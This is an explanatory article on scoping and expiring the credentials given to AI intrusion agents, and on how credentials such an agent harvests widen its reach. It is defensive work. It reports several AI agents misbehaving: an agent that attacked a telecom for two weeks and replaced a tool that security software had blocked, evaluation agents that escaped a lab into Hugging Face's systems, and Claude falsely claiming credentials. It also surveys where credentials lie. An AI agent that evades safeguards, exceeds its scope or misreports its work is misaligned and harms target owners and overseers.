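# Narrowly scoped, short-lived credentials for AI intrusion agents

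## Intrusion agents and the two sources of their credentials

A credential is anything a computer system accepts as proof of who is asking for access, such as a password, key or token. Its scope is the set of systems and actions it is valid for. Security engineers have long advised organizations to issue credentials with a small scope and a short life, so that a leaked one gives little access and soon expires. This advice is easy enough to follow for an employee or a backup program, but harder for an intrusion agent, an AI system that carries out the steps of a break-in by itself, using tools such as a command shell (the text interface administrators use to control a machine). The agent's operator is the person or organization that runs it and answers for what it does. The target owner is the organization whose systems the agent enters, with or without the owner's consent.

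An intrusion agent is a language model plus a harness, ordinary software that connects the model to tools. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* describes the harness of ARTEX, an open-source framework that appeared in July 2026. The harness supplies a command shell, a shared record of discoveries, and a planner that splits an intrusion into tasks for several agents. The model is replaceable, and ARTEX can connect to models from several companies.

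Intrusion agents vary in how much they do by themselves. In most of the campaigns that security companies have described, a person picks the targets and occasionally intervenes. In November 2026 Google's threat analysts said they had for the first time seen attackers automate the discovery and exploitation of software flaws with no human involved, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). That finding is about how attackers get in, and does not show an agent running a whole intrusion unsupervised, from choosing the target to stealing the data.

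### How a break-in usually goes

A break-in starts with a foothold, meaning some control over one machine, which the attacker gains through a flaw in an internet-facing program or through a leaked login. The first machine rarely holds what the attacker came for, and the compromised program often runs with few rights. So the attacker next looks for more rights on the same machine, ideally those of an administrator, who can read the memory and files of every other user. The attacker then searches for credentials. Normal use leaves them on a computer as traces of logins in memory, passwords in scripts, keys in configuration files, and open sessions in browsers. The attacker uses one of these to log in to another machine, a step known as lateral movement, and repeats the search for rights and credentials there.

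An intruder with a stolen credential can move to another machine without exploiting a flaw in it, because the machine is designed to accept valid credentials. Patching therefore doesn't prevent this kind of lateral movement. Google's analysts say AI agents have changed the speed and scale of intrusions but not their mechanics, which still include the use of compromised credentials.

Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) summarizes the security company Kaspersky's timings of one campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America. The attackers got in by hand through a database server, looked around for about a day and went quiet for two weeks before installing an agent. Within two minutes the agent had surveyed the machine and secured lasting access to it. It then spent about five hours mapping the domain, the group of Windows machines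 and accounts that share one central login system. A few days later it moved to other machines, collected credentials on several of them and exported a database, all in less than an hour. Gaining control of the domain administrators' accounts took three to four days from the agent's installation, but the activity Kaspersky timed adds up to only about six hours.

### Two checks at the door

When the agent presents a credential to the next machine, the machine makes two separate checks. Authentication establishes who is asking, and authorization establishes what that person or program may do. For example, a backup program may have its own account on a file server, with permission to read every file because it has to back them all up. An intruder who finds the account's password can log in as the backup program and read every file too.

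MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, explains in *Credential Access* (2018) that a thief who uses a stolen credential takes on the account's identity and all of its permissions, and becomes harder for defenders to detect. Checks on identity and permissions don't establish why the account is being used. A defender can therefore make the credential fail when the wrong party presents it, or limit it so that it gives access to very little.

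How easily a credential can fail in a thief's hands depends mostly on its kind.

- A password is a secret string that a person or program presents at login. Anyone who learns it can use it until its owner changes it, unless the login also demands some second proof.
- A password hash is the output of a one-way calculation on a password, which a system stores so that it can check passwords without keeping them. An attacker can guess passwords until one produces the same hash, and an older Windows login method accepts the hash itself in place of the password.
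- A Kerberos ticket is a time-limited, encrypted pass from Kerberos, the standard login protocol of Windows domains. The domain's central server issues it after login, and the user's machine shows it to other services instead of sending the password again.
- A bearer token works for whoever presents it. The cookie that keeps a browser logged in to a website is the everyday example, which is why captured session data can give an attacker an account without its password, as Help Net Security's *An average of 8 minutes is all hackers need to log in* (2026) notes.
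- A static API key is a fixed string by which one program identifies itself to another, often to a cloud service. It usually stays valid until somebody remembers to withdraw it.
- A private key is the secret half of a mathematically linked pair. Its holder uses it to answer a challenge that anyone with the public half can check, so the key itself never crosses the network.
- A signing key lets its holder make new valid tokens, tickets or certificates. A thief who has one no longer needs to steal identities and can manufacture them, administrators' included.

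A static API key or long-lived bearer token shows only that someone has it, not who they are. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that NIST, the American standards body, has warned about this. NIST wants credentials for AI agents to be created on demand, restricted to the intended recipient and valid only as long as necessary. That is sound advice for credentials deliberately given to an agent, but an intrusion agent also has credentials that nobody deliberately gave it.

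### Issued and harvested

An issued credential is one that the operator or the target owner deliberately gives the agent, such as an ordinary staff account or a key to the private network that employees use to connect from home. The issuer chooses its scope and expiry date and can withdraw it. A harvested credential is one that the agent finds in memory, in files, in a directory service (the central database of a network's accounts) or in public places. Somebody chose its scope for a different holder and a different job, possibly years ago, and may have made it very broad.

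Some credentials are hard to classify as either issued or harvested. In October 2026 a China-linked group that the security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda used ARTEX against a Greek government body. Help Net Security reports that the operator gave the agent a 2022 export from the body's mail server, which contained authentication keys that had probably not changed since. The agent used those keys to forge an administrator's token and read mailboxes. Strictly, the keys were issued credentials, since the operator supplied them deliberately, but they were like harvested ones in that the operator could not control what they gave access to or when they expired.

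An operator can issue an intrusion agent a credential that works for only one account on one machine for one hour. If the agent then finds an administrator's password in a script on that machine, the expiry of the issued credential does not limit the agent's use of the password. The number of systems it can log in to may grow with every machine it enters.

SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* covers a roundup of incidents from the third quarter of 2026 by the OWASP GenAI Security Project, a community body for software security. The roundup concludes that restrictions written into a prompt cannot reliably contain an autonomous agent on their own, so telling an agent not to use the credentials it finds is not a reliable safeguard by itself. It recommends narrowly scoped credentials, among other measures. The operator can narrow the scope of the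 credentials it issues today, but someone else must already have done so for any the agent harvests, and who that is depends on the setting.

### Who controls the target's login systems

The same intrusion agent can be used for authorized testing or for attacks, and nothing in the agent itself determines whether the target's owner has consented. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that ARTEX's author withdrew it in October 2026 after widespread abuse and said that it was only for authorized penetration testing.

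In a contracted penetration test, the target owner has agreed to the intrusion. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) defines a penetration test as a structured assessment in which experts simulate attacks to find weaknesses before criminals do. The contract sets the scope, meaning which systems the testers may enter and what they may do there. The target owner runs the login systems and the operator runs the agent, so each controls half of what is needed to limit a credential the agent harvests. Suppose a hospital group gives a testing firm's agent one ordinary staff account and asks whether it can reach patient records from there. The hospital can cancel that account at any moment. It can also cancel an administrator's password that the agent finds on a ward computer, but only once the firm reports it or the hospital notices.

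The example is hypothetical because there is little public evidence about agents on live contracts. He and colleagues collected 81 papers from 2023 to June 2026, and most of the general-purpose systems they tabulated ran in simulated laboratories or on hacking-puzzle platforms.

In a laboratory evaluation, the operator controls both sources of credentials. It builds the target network, so it owns every login system there and in principle knows each credential the agent could harvest, because it planted them all. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, built such a network, called The Last Ones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the task as a simulated corporate attack in 32 steps, including credential theft and lateral movement, that ends with the removal of data from a protected database. AISI's *Our evaluation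 of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version did so in 6 of 10, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

AISI notes that the network had no active defenders and that the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. The result therefore does not show how the agent would perform if someone revoked a stolen credential partway through. The laboratory's control also ends at the edge of its own network. In July 2026, OpenAI's evaluation agents got out and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

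In a covert state operation, the operator controls none of the target's login systems, and the target's owner does not know the operator exists. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes one such operation from September 2025. A group that Anthropic attributes to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude model to attack roughly 30 organizations, and a handful of the intrusions succeeded. The agents extracted certificates from configuration files, tested harvested credentials against internal services and worked out which systems each credential opened. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People made a few of the decisions, including whether to use harvested credentials for lateral movement.

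That approval step was almost the only limit the operators could impose. They knew which credentials their agents had found but could not make them expire sooner. The target owners could have revoked any of them but did not know they should.

### What changes when the intruder is an agent

Human intruders have always harvested credentials, but agents make the problem more urgent because they try far more things and keep going. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that an intruder at a keyboard typically issues up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). CrowdStrike also saw the agents follow several routes at once, through web applications, cloud services, mail and Windows logins, and switch when one failed, according to National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*.

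Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* describes an agent that attacked a telecommunications provider and its customers for more than two weeks while its operator occasionally sent messages such as "Go on". When security software blocked one of the agent's tools, it wrote a replacement. It also collected dozens of sets of credentials, as well as private keys. The account comes from the agent's own transcripts, which the security firm Malbear Labs found in an unprotected directory. Malbear does not say whether it checked the claims with the victims.

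A person who finds forty passwords will probably try the three that look promising, while an agent can try all forty on every machine it can find. Forgotten accounts with excessive rights used to be partly protected because finding them was tedious, and agents are removing that protection.

Intrusion agents also have weaknesses. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, so its operators had to check its results. Google's analysts say that current frameworks sacrifice stealth for speed and leave traces that make them easier to catch. Those traces give the target's owner a chance to notice the intrusion and cancel any credentials the agent has found, though the FBI warned in its November 2026 notice on ARTEX that the speed of these attacks leaves defenders little time to organize a response.

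## Issuing the agent's own credentials

An intrusion agent needs issued credentials for its operator's own services as well as for the target. In the hospital example, the testing firm's agent has to log in to the hospital's network with an ordinary staff account, which the hospital issues, and write its findings to the firm's own store with a credential that the firm issues. In a covert operation, nobody at the target knowingly issues credentials, so the operator can apply the procedure below only to its own servers and services.

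1. List the systems the agent has to reach and what it has to do on each. The agreed scope is the outer limit, but the list should be much shorter, because it covers only what the agent needs at the start. For the hospital test that might be a connection to the private network, a login on one workstation, and permission to add entries to the findings store.
2. Create a separate identity for each run of the agent. If the firm runs five agents at once, it creates five identities, so that the logs show which agent did what and the firm can cancel one without stopping the others.
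3. Narrow each credential by resource (which files or machines), action (reading, writing, deleting), audience (which service should accept it) and network location (where requests may come from).
4. Set a lifetime that matches the piece of work.
5. Decide who may renew the credential and when renewals stop. The agent should not be able to renew it alone.
6. Log each issue, with the run, the scope, the expiry time, the approver and the credential's identifier, but without the secret itself. An issuer can't cancel credentials it has lost track of.

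The list in step 1 is harder to write for an intrusion agent than for ordinary software. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, advises developers in *Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* to start an agent with no permissions and work out what it needs from logs of what it has used. That suits a backup program, which does the same thing every night, but an intrusion agent does something different on every network. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe this as a general difficulty with agents, which often discover that they need something only after seeing intermediate results. The first grant therefore has to let the agent explore while limiting what it can do next.

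A limit set in step 3 does nothing unless some system refuses requests that break it. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to open one port in a cloud firewall. AWS can restrict the agent's credential to adding rules to that firewall, but it may have no way to restrict the port number. Before issuing a credential, the paper's prototype checks that some system enforces each limit, and refuses to issue one if any limit is unenforced. An issuer without such software can check by hand, writing the name of the enforcing system next to each limit.

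### How an issuer makes a narrow credential

On AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a program can take on temporarily, using session credentials issued by AWS's token service. Whoever requests the session can attach a session policy, which is a second list of permissions, and the session gets only the permissions that appear in both lists. If the role allows reading and writing in ten storage areas and the session policy allows only writing in one of them, the session can only write in that one area. A session policy can't add permissions that the role lacks. If the requester doesn't attach one, the session gets all of the role's permissions.

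The issuer can add conditions on the region, the time, the labels attached to a resource and the private network that a request comes from. These conditions restrict the circumstances in which the permissions apply without changing the permissions themselves. A network condition makes the credential a bound credential, which works only with a particular key, machine, workload or network location. A thief who copies the credential to a machine outside the network can't use it, but an intruder already inside the network still can.

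OAuth, the standard that online services use to let a program act for a user without the user's password, has its own way to narrow a token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues and usually called RFC 8693, defines how a program trades one token for another. The program sends its existing token to an authorization server, the service that issues tokens, and asks for a new one. According to Authlete's *RFC 8693 OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the request must contain the existing token and its type. It can also specify the audience, resource and scope, and include a second token that identifies who is acting. The testing firm could use this to trade a general login token for one that only the findings store accepts and that only allows new entries. If the new token leaks, the firm's mail service should refuse it because it names a different audience, provided the service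 checks.

The IETF standard distinguishes delegation, in which the new token names both the user and the agent acting for that user, from impersonation, in which the receiving service sees only the user. Delegation is better for an agent because the service's logs show that an agent was involved. Exchanging a token doesn't automatically narrow the agent's permissions, because the authorization server decides what to grant. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) judge that the standard partly meets the requirement that each handover can only reduce an agent's authority.

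For machines that administrators reach by SSH, the standard protocol for a remote command line, the issuer can use short-lived certificates. The agent generates a private key, and a certificate authority, a service the machines already trust, signs the matching public key along with a list of permitted account names, a start and end time, and optionally the network addresses from which the agent may connect. At login, the machine checks the signature, the time, the account name and any address limit, then makes the agent prove that it holds the private key, so a copied certificate is useless without the key. The machine doesn't repeat these checks after login, so a connection that the agent opens one minute before the certificate expires can stay open for hours. To end access on time, the issuer also has to limit the length of connections.

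Kubernetes, an open-source system for running programs across many machines, issues tokens to programs through service accounts, which are identities for software. A program runs in a pod, a small group of containers that Kubernetes starts and stops together, and a central API server receives the requests to read or change anything in the cluster. Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts* includes a sample token with these fields:

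| Field | What it holds in the sample | Who checks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Issuer (iss) | The cluster that made the token | The receiving service, which also checks the signature against that cluster's public key |
| Subject (sub) | The service account and its namespace, a subdivision of the cluster | The API server, which looks up what that account may do |
| Audience (aud) | One web address | The receiving service, which should reject tokens meant for others |
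| Not before, expiry (nbf, exp) | A period of exactly one hour | The receiving service, against its clock |
| Token identifier (jti) | A unique number | Nobody; it identifies the token in logs |
| Pod name and number | The pod that holds the token | The API server, which rejects the token once the pod is gone |
| Node name and number | The machine the pod runs on | Nobody, when a program presents the token |

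The token has no field for actions or network location. Permissions come from cluster rules that apply to the service account, so two agents that share an account have the same rights even if each has its own token. The Kubernetes developers call these tokens "bound" because each depends on a pod, but they aren't bound credentials, since someone who copies one can use it from another machine as long as the pod exists and the API server is reachable. The designers planned in 2019 to tie tokens to a cryptographic key "eventually", but the sample token has no field for one.

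### The first credential

An agent has to prove its identity before a service will issue it a credential, but it starts with no credential to prove it with. This is the bootstrap problem. The easy workaround is to put a long-lived secret in the agent's configuration and let the agent use it to fetch short-lived tokens. Anyone who steals the secret can then fetch tokens for as long as the secret works, so the short token lifetimes provide very little protection.

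A better approach is for the platform that starts the agent to confirm its identity. In the design from Kubernetes' *Bound Service Account Tokens* (2019), each machine in the cluster runs a supervising program. When a pod starts on the machine, this program uses its own credential to request a token for the pod. The API server accepts the request only if the token will be bound to that pod, and the supervising program then puts the token in a file inside the pod. The agent needs no starting secret because the platform can identify the pod it started. It also never handles the supervising program's credential.

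According to Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods*, a cluster can publish the public keys that outside services need to check its tokens. A cloud provider's token service can then accept a pod's token as proof of identity and return a role session, without either side storing a password.

The token file is a particular weakness for an intrusion agent because an agent with a command shell can read any file that its user account can read. If the harness and the shell run in the same container, the agent can read the harness's token and use it directly, bypassing any checks the harness makes. The operator can stop Kubernetes from placing a token in the agent's pod and run the software that requests credentials where the agent's shell can't reach it.

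An experiment by Dantuluri and Sundi illustrates how much depends on this first identity. They built a small program that issues tokens, each tied to the workload that should use it, and then attacked it. A stolen token failed when another workload presented it, but worked when the attacker could also present the victim's workload identity. They had expected the second result and state it as an assumption of the design.

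### Just-in-time access

Just-in-time access means granting a right only when a task needs it and withdrawing it when the task ends. Suppose the hospital's agent has spent a day failing to get into the pharmacy server, and the hospital still wants to know what an intruder could do from there. The hospital can grant the agent's staff account a login on that server for 30 minutes. Penetration testers often start from an "assumed breach" like this to save time on a step that a patient attacker would probably manage.

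Just-in-time access limits how long an agent holds a right, while short-lived tokens limit how long each token works. An agent that still has the right can request a new token when the old one expires, but once the right is withdrawn, the next request fails. Issuing 15-minute tokens under a permanent right therefore limits what a thief can do with a stolen token, but the agent can keep renewing its access.

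AWS recommends automated workflows that grant extra permissions and revoke them when the operation finishes or the session expires. The approval has to come from outside the agent, because a model that can approve its own requests will sometimes approve them by mistake or because of text an attacker planted. A fixed rule can approve requests that are clearly inside the agreed scope, and a person can review the rest. Agents work so fast that a person who has to approve everything will either delay the test or start approving requests without checking them.

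### How long credentials should last

AWS advises sessions of 15 to 60 minutes for agents. According to AWS's *AssumeRole*, a role session can last from 15 minutes to 12 hours and lasts one hour by default. A session obtained through another role session is limited to one hour. The low end of the advised range is therefore the shortest session AWS will issue, so an agent with a two-minute task gets a session of at least 15 minutes.

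He and Yu report using AWS sessions that last 900 seconds, which is plausible, and Kubernetes tokens that last 60 seconds, which conflicts with Kubernetes' documentation. According to Kubernetes' *Projected Volumes*, a token lasts an hour by default and must last at least 600 seconds. The 2019 design and the code that checks token requests in Kubernetes' *validation* (2025) set the same minimum. He and Yu ran their tests on version 1.28, which was released between the two, so the minimum was probably the same then. Their software might apply a 60-second limit of its own, but they describe the figure as the lifetime they request from Kubernetes. Operators should plan on tokens lasting at least ten minutes, ten times as long as the paper suggests.

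Kubernetes tokens can also last far longer than their owners expect. Older programs read their token once and never reloaded it, so the API server can extend the tokens that pods receive automatically to a year, while reporting a lifetime of one to two hours to the program. Administrators can turn off this extension, which is on by default. A sample token in the Kubernetes guide to configuring service accounts is valid for 365 days, though a separate field marks it as due for replacement after 3,607 seconds. The token stops working when its pod is gone, but pods can run for months. The API server extends only tokens requested for the standard 3,607 seconds, so requesting a different lifetime should avoid the extension.

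Kubernetes does little by default to stop users from requesting tokens that last too long. A customer of Red Hat, which sells a version of Kubernetes, reported that users could request tokens lasting more than 130 years. Administrators can set a maximum lifetime, and operators that run agents should do so.

Suppose an issuer creates a 15-minute token, and two minutes later the hospital phones the testing firm and tells it to stop. If the services that accept the token check only its signature and expiry time, it will work for another 13 minutes, and the firm cannot use the issuing service to end it early. At 1,500 commands an hour, the rate that Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike gave for ARTEX, an agent could run about 325 commands in that time, compared with about nine for a person typing 40 an hour.

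The firm can shut down the agent, which is usually enough. The 13 minutes matter when a copy of the token exists elsewhere, for example with a second agent or in a tool that the agent left running on a hospital computer.

Renewal affects how long an agent keeps its access after a stop order. Kubernetes replaces a pod's token once 80 percent of its lifetime has passed. On that schedule, an agent with 15-minute tokens gets a new one every 12 minutes, so its newest token always has between 3 and 15 minutes left. If a stop order comes at a random moment and also ends renewal, the agent keeps its access for another 9 minutes on average. If nobody tells the issuing service to stop renewing, the agent can go on indefinitely. Whoever has the authority to stop a test should therefore also be able to switch off renewal without help from the agent.

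Revoking a credential ends it early only if the revocation reaches the service that accepts the credential. Kubernetes has no way to cancel a single token of this type. An administrator can delete the pod, and the API server then refuses the pod's tokens no later than 60 seconds after the pod's scheduled end. Services that check the token without asking the API server will keep accepting it until it expires. The software that He and Yu built stopped issuing new credentials an average of 2.6 seconds after a revocation order, and 5.2 seconds at the slowest. Credentials it had already issued remained valid until they expired, so an AWS session that started just before the order would still have almost 15 minutes to run.

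Very short lifetimes can also cause problems. The agent that Kaspersky timed took about five hours to map a domain, and a token that expires during such a job interrupts the work unless something renews it. Each renewal also depends on the issuing service being up. Speed is less of a problem. In He and Yu's measurements, AWS typically took 46.7 milliseconds to issue a session and Kubernetes took 12.1 milliseconds to issue a token. AWS started to refuse requests beyond about 240 a second, which would matter to a very large fleet of agents but hardly to one penetration test.

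### How narrow issuing goes wrong

In the simplest failure, an agent is refused, requests wider access, and gets it because the approval workflow sees nothing unusual in the request. AWS lists a version of this among the common mistakes. Teams widen an agent's permissions when it hits access errors, without asking whether it should have attempted the action, and never remove the extra permissions. The risk is greater with an intrusion agent because its job is to run into refusals and look for ways past them. The issuer can set a fixed end time for the whole run, limit the number of renewals, and have repeated refusals alert a person.

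Another common failure is a role that is broader than the task. A developer gives the agent's role access to all storage for convenience and relies on a session policy to narrow that access. This works only if the agent cannot take on the role without the policy, since doing so would give it the role's full access. Software outside the agent should therefore request the session and give the agent only the narrowed credentials.

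Permission to create accounts or keys is especially dangerous in a role, because the new credentials can outlive the session that made them. AWS recommends giving every agent role a permission boundary, which limits what the role can do even if someone later loosens its other policies. It also recommends a quarterly review to remove unused permissions. A quarter is a long time in a penetration test, so the firm would do better to delete the role when the contract ends.

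Several agents may also share one credential, as OpenAI's did for Artifactory, a store for software packages. The credential then needs every permission that any of the agents needs. If ten agents each need a different server, each can reach all ten. The logs don't show which agent acted, and cancelling the credential stops them all. Sharing happens easily because Kubernetes gives every pod in a namespace the same default service account unless someone chooses another. Popular toolkits for building agents don't prevent it either. Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. They found that none of the three has built-in limits on the authority one agent passes to another, so developers have to add their own.

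The most serious failure is a flaw in the service that issues the tokens. That service has to hold either a signing key or a role broad enough to cover everything it hands out, so anyone who controls it can make valid credentials for any agent, and perhaps for administrators. Expiry dates don't help, since the attacker can make new tokens. ARTEX used keys of this sort, from a Greek mail server, to forge an administrator's token. An operator can reduce the damage by running a separate issuing service for each engagement, with a role that covers only the agreed scope. Neither He and Yu nor Dantuluri and Sundi tested a compromised issuing service, because both pairs assume that it is sound.

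### What the 2026 papers tested

He and Yu built a prototype of a broker, a service that authenticates on the agent's behalf, and measured its speed on live AWS and Kubernetes systems. To test its security, they ran 1,000 cases of each of nine types of bad request or fault, such as altered requests, reused approvals and an unreachable revocation service, and the broker rejected all of them. But they wrote the defence and chose the attacks themselves, and the tests didn't include an agent trying to find a way around the broker. Besides the 60-second token, another doubtful number is the time AWS takes to issue a session, which they give as 46.7 milliseconds in one place and 105.2 in another. The evidence that a broker can be fast enough is decent, but the evidence for the exact figures is weaker.

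Dantuluri and Sundi tested a much smaller program, about 160 lines long. It withstood 11 attacks on its design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. They then simulated 2,000 cases in which an attacker takes over an agent that is working for another agent, in an invented environment with 8,100 possible actions. With a single broad bearer token, the captured agent could take all 8,100. With narrowed tokens it could take 1.5 on average, exactly the actions in its assigned task. The 8,100 follows from the assumption that the broad token allows every action, so the more useful result is that the narrowed figure doesn't grow with the size of the environment. None of the tests used a live model. Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells a related product, and they haven't released the code.

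Zhou and Zhang argue in a survey that researchers should measure the unauthorized actions an agent could still have taken as well as what it did, and the simulation is a simple version of that. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) review 89 sources and propose seven requirements and a reference architecture, which they apply on paper to three deployable configurations. They consider two problems largely unsolved: enforcing limits while the agent runs, and limiting the combined effect of many individually permitted actions.

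Some of the standards work is also still in draft. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way for tokens to show which agent is acting for whom, which existing OAuth standards lack. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six formats for recording a chain of agents across successive token exchanges. An operator can't assume that the services an agent uses will support either proposal.

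He and Yu's guarantee also depends on a condition that an intrusion agent is likely to break. They show that an agent can't change a production system without the broker's approval, provided it holds no other credential that would let it do so. Dantuluri and Sundi's count of 1.5 reachable actions likewise covers only the authority delegated to the agent, not any password it might find.

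## What an intrusion adds to the credentials issued

An intrusion agent usually soon gains access to more credentials than it was issued. In the hospital test, the agent starts on a ward computer with one staff account, but that computer also holds credentials belonging to other people and to programs. Most are there because something needs them to work, so the hospital can't delete them all.

### Where credentials lie

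The agent's rights on a machine determine what it can read there, so it can get fewer of the credentials below with an ordinary account than with an administrator account.

An intruder can find password hashes, Kerberos tickets, private keys and tokens in process memory, the working storage of running programs. Windows keeps a logged-in user's hashes and tickets there so that the user can open a shared folder or a mailbox without retyping the password. If an administrator logs in to the ward computer to repair it, the administrator's hash may stay in memory until logout or restart, depending on how the administrator connected. Private keys are also exposed in the memory of server programs, because a program that signs with a key normally has to load it.

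Configuration files and scripts yield passwords, static API keys and private keys, often in plain text. A backup script that runs unattended, for example, has to read its password from somewhere. A vault, which stores secrets and releases or uses them under rules, can take the password out of the script. But the script then needs a credential for the vault, which is the bootstrap problem again. Credentials in scripts also tend to go unchanged the longest, since changing one means finding every script that uses it.

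An intruder can get saved passwords and session cookies from browser stores. The browser sends a session cookie with each request to identify the user to the website, and must store it on disk to keep the user logged in after a restart. Browsers encrypt these stores, usually relying on the user's operating system account, so a program running under that account can often decrypt them.

A cloud metadata service is an address that programs on a cloud machine can query for information about the machine, including temporary credentials for its role. Cloud providers offer it so that a machine can get its first credentials without a stored key. The service can identify which machine sent a request but usually not which program, so an intruder's program can get the same credentials as the legitimate one. The credentials expire within hours, but an intruder who is still on the machine can request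 new ones.

Kubernetes keeps passwords, certificates and keys in objects called Secrets and gives them to pods as files or settings. It has to do this unattended because it may restart a pod on another machine at any moment. An intruder with a shell in one pod can read that pod's secrets and its service account token, if there is one. Anyone with administrator access to the underlying machine can read the secrets of every pod running on it. If a pod's service account has permission to read all Secrets in its namespace, an intruder who gets the token from that pod can read them all.

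An intruder can use a directory service to get more credentials, with or without access to its password store. A domain controller, the server that handles logins for a Windows domain, stores a hash of every account's password so that it can check logins. It also stores the signing key for the domain's Kerberos tickets. Ordinary accounts can't read that store, but they can request tickets for the services in the domain, and part of each ticket is encrypted with a key derived from the service account's password. If that password is guessable, an intruder can find it by testing guesses against the ticket on another computer, without causing failed logins that someone might notice.

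### Counting what the agent can reach

The reachable set is every system the agent can authenticate to once the credentials on each system it enters are counted. Anyone who knows what lies on each machine can work it out:

1. Start with the systems that the issued credentials open.
2. Collect every credential the agent could read on those systems.
3. Add every system that those credentials open.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a round adds nothing.

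Let S₀ be the systems the issued credentials open, K(S) the credentials readable on the systems in S, and O(K) the systems that the credentials in K open. Each round computes Sₙ₊₁ = Sₙ ∪ O(K(Sₙ)). The set never shrinks and the network is finite, so the set must eventually stop growing, and it is then the reachable set. The issuer chooses S₀, but K and O describe the target's network, and the terms of the issued credentials don't change them.

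The idea that an intrusion gains credentials as it spreads is much older than AI agents. Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) named the "identity snowball attack" in *Heat-ray*, describing an intrusion that uses the accounts logged in on one machine to attack others. *Enterprise Cyber Resiliency Against Lateral Movement* (2019) describes the calculation of this spread as repeated walks over a network of users and machines, and defines reachability as the fraction of machines the walks can reach. *The epidemiology of lateral movement* (2019) builds its map from an organization's own records of who has administrator access where and who is logged in at the time.

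### A network of six systems

Suppose the hospital's grant opens only workstation A. An administrator has left a hash in A's memory that opens file server B. B holds a service ticket for build server C, which assembles and installs the hospital's software, and a script containing a key to cloud account D. C holds a deployment token that opens domain controller E. It also holds a VPN key, which sets up an encrypted connection to another network and opens server F at a partner laboratory. F is outside the agreed scope.

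The agent reaches B in the first round, C and D in the second, and E and F in the third. A fourth round adds nothing. The limits on the grant don't apply to the hash, the ticket or the keys. If the hospital had granted access to A, B and C at the start, the agent would have reached the same six systems in one round. In this network, the narrow grant delays the agent by two rounds but protects none of the six systems. If the hospital had instead started the agent in cloud account D, which holds no credentials for other systems, the agent would have reached only D. The choice of starting point matters more here than how long the grant lasts.

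The hospital can shrink the set by making one of the harvested credentials useless. The table shows the effect of removing each one in turn, with the agent starting on A.

| Credential removed | Systems the agent still reaches | Systems saved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | A, B, C, D, E, F | 0 |
| Administrator's hash on A | A | 5 |
| Service ticket on B | A, B, D | 3 |
| Cloud key on B | A, B, C, E, F | 1 |
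| Deployment token on C | A, B, C, D, F | 1 |
| VPN key on C | A, B, C, D, E | 1 |

If the intruder starts at A, the administrator's hash is the best single credential to remove, because every path from A runs through it. An intruder who breaks into B through a flaw in the file server never needs the hash, so removing it protects nothing, but removing the service ticket still protects C, E and F. A hospital that can make only one change and doesn't know where the next intruder will start might reasonably choose the ticket.

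Researchers often look for such points with betweenness, the number of shortest paths between pairs of systems that run through a given system. *The epidemiology of lateral movement* uses it to find "gatekeepers", where extra monitoring would give early warning. *Thinking in Graphs* (dos Santos, 2026) uses it to find the steps whose removal would break the most attack chains. In the six-system network, B and C tie, with four paths through each. Betweenness treats every starting point alike, which suits a hospital planning its general defences. For one test with a known starting point, removing each credential in turn and counting again is clearer.

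Disabling a credential everywhere can protect more systems than blocking it at one machine. Suppose every machine has the same administrator password, so the hash on A opens both B and C. If the hospital blocks the hash only at B, the agent goes directly to C and from there to domain controller E. Control of E gives it every machine in the domain, including B, and the script on B then gives it D. The agent still reaches all six systems, in four rounds instead of two. Disabling the hash everywhere still protects five of the six.

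### What the count leaves out

The number of readable credentials depends on the rights the agent is assumed to have on each machine. The worst case is that it becomes an administrator on every machine it enters. If it keeps only the rights each credential brings, the set may be much smaller, because an ordinary user on machine A can't read the administrator's hash. An operator planning a test should probably assume the worst case, since trying to gain more rights on a machine is part of the agent's job.

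The count leaves out software flaws. An agent that can break into a seventh system through an unpatched program gains that system and everything readable on it, so even the worst case for credentials doesn't cover the whole intrusion. The count can also be too high, because a firewall may block a valid credential when the agent connects from the wrong part of the network. The set also changes as people log in and out, so a count at noon can miss an administrator who logs in at two to repair the workstation.

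Not everyone who could use the count has the data for it. A laboratory that planted the credentials has the data. A hospital knows its accounts and permissions but seldom knows every password in every script. The testing firm and a state's covert operator know only what their agents have found so far.

Products that manage issued credentials don't fill this gap. SpecterOps (2025), a security company, argues that such products could not have stopped one group's spread through a victim's network because they manage explicit permissions and a credential's first use, not the secrets an intruder abuses after logging in. SpecterOps has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells software that maps attack paths, but the argument follows from the definition of the reachable set.

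### What laboratory experiments have found

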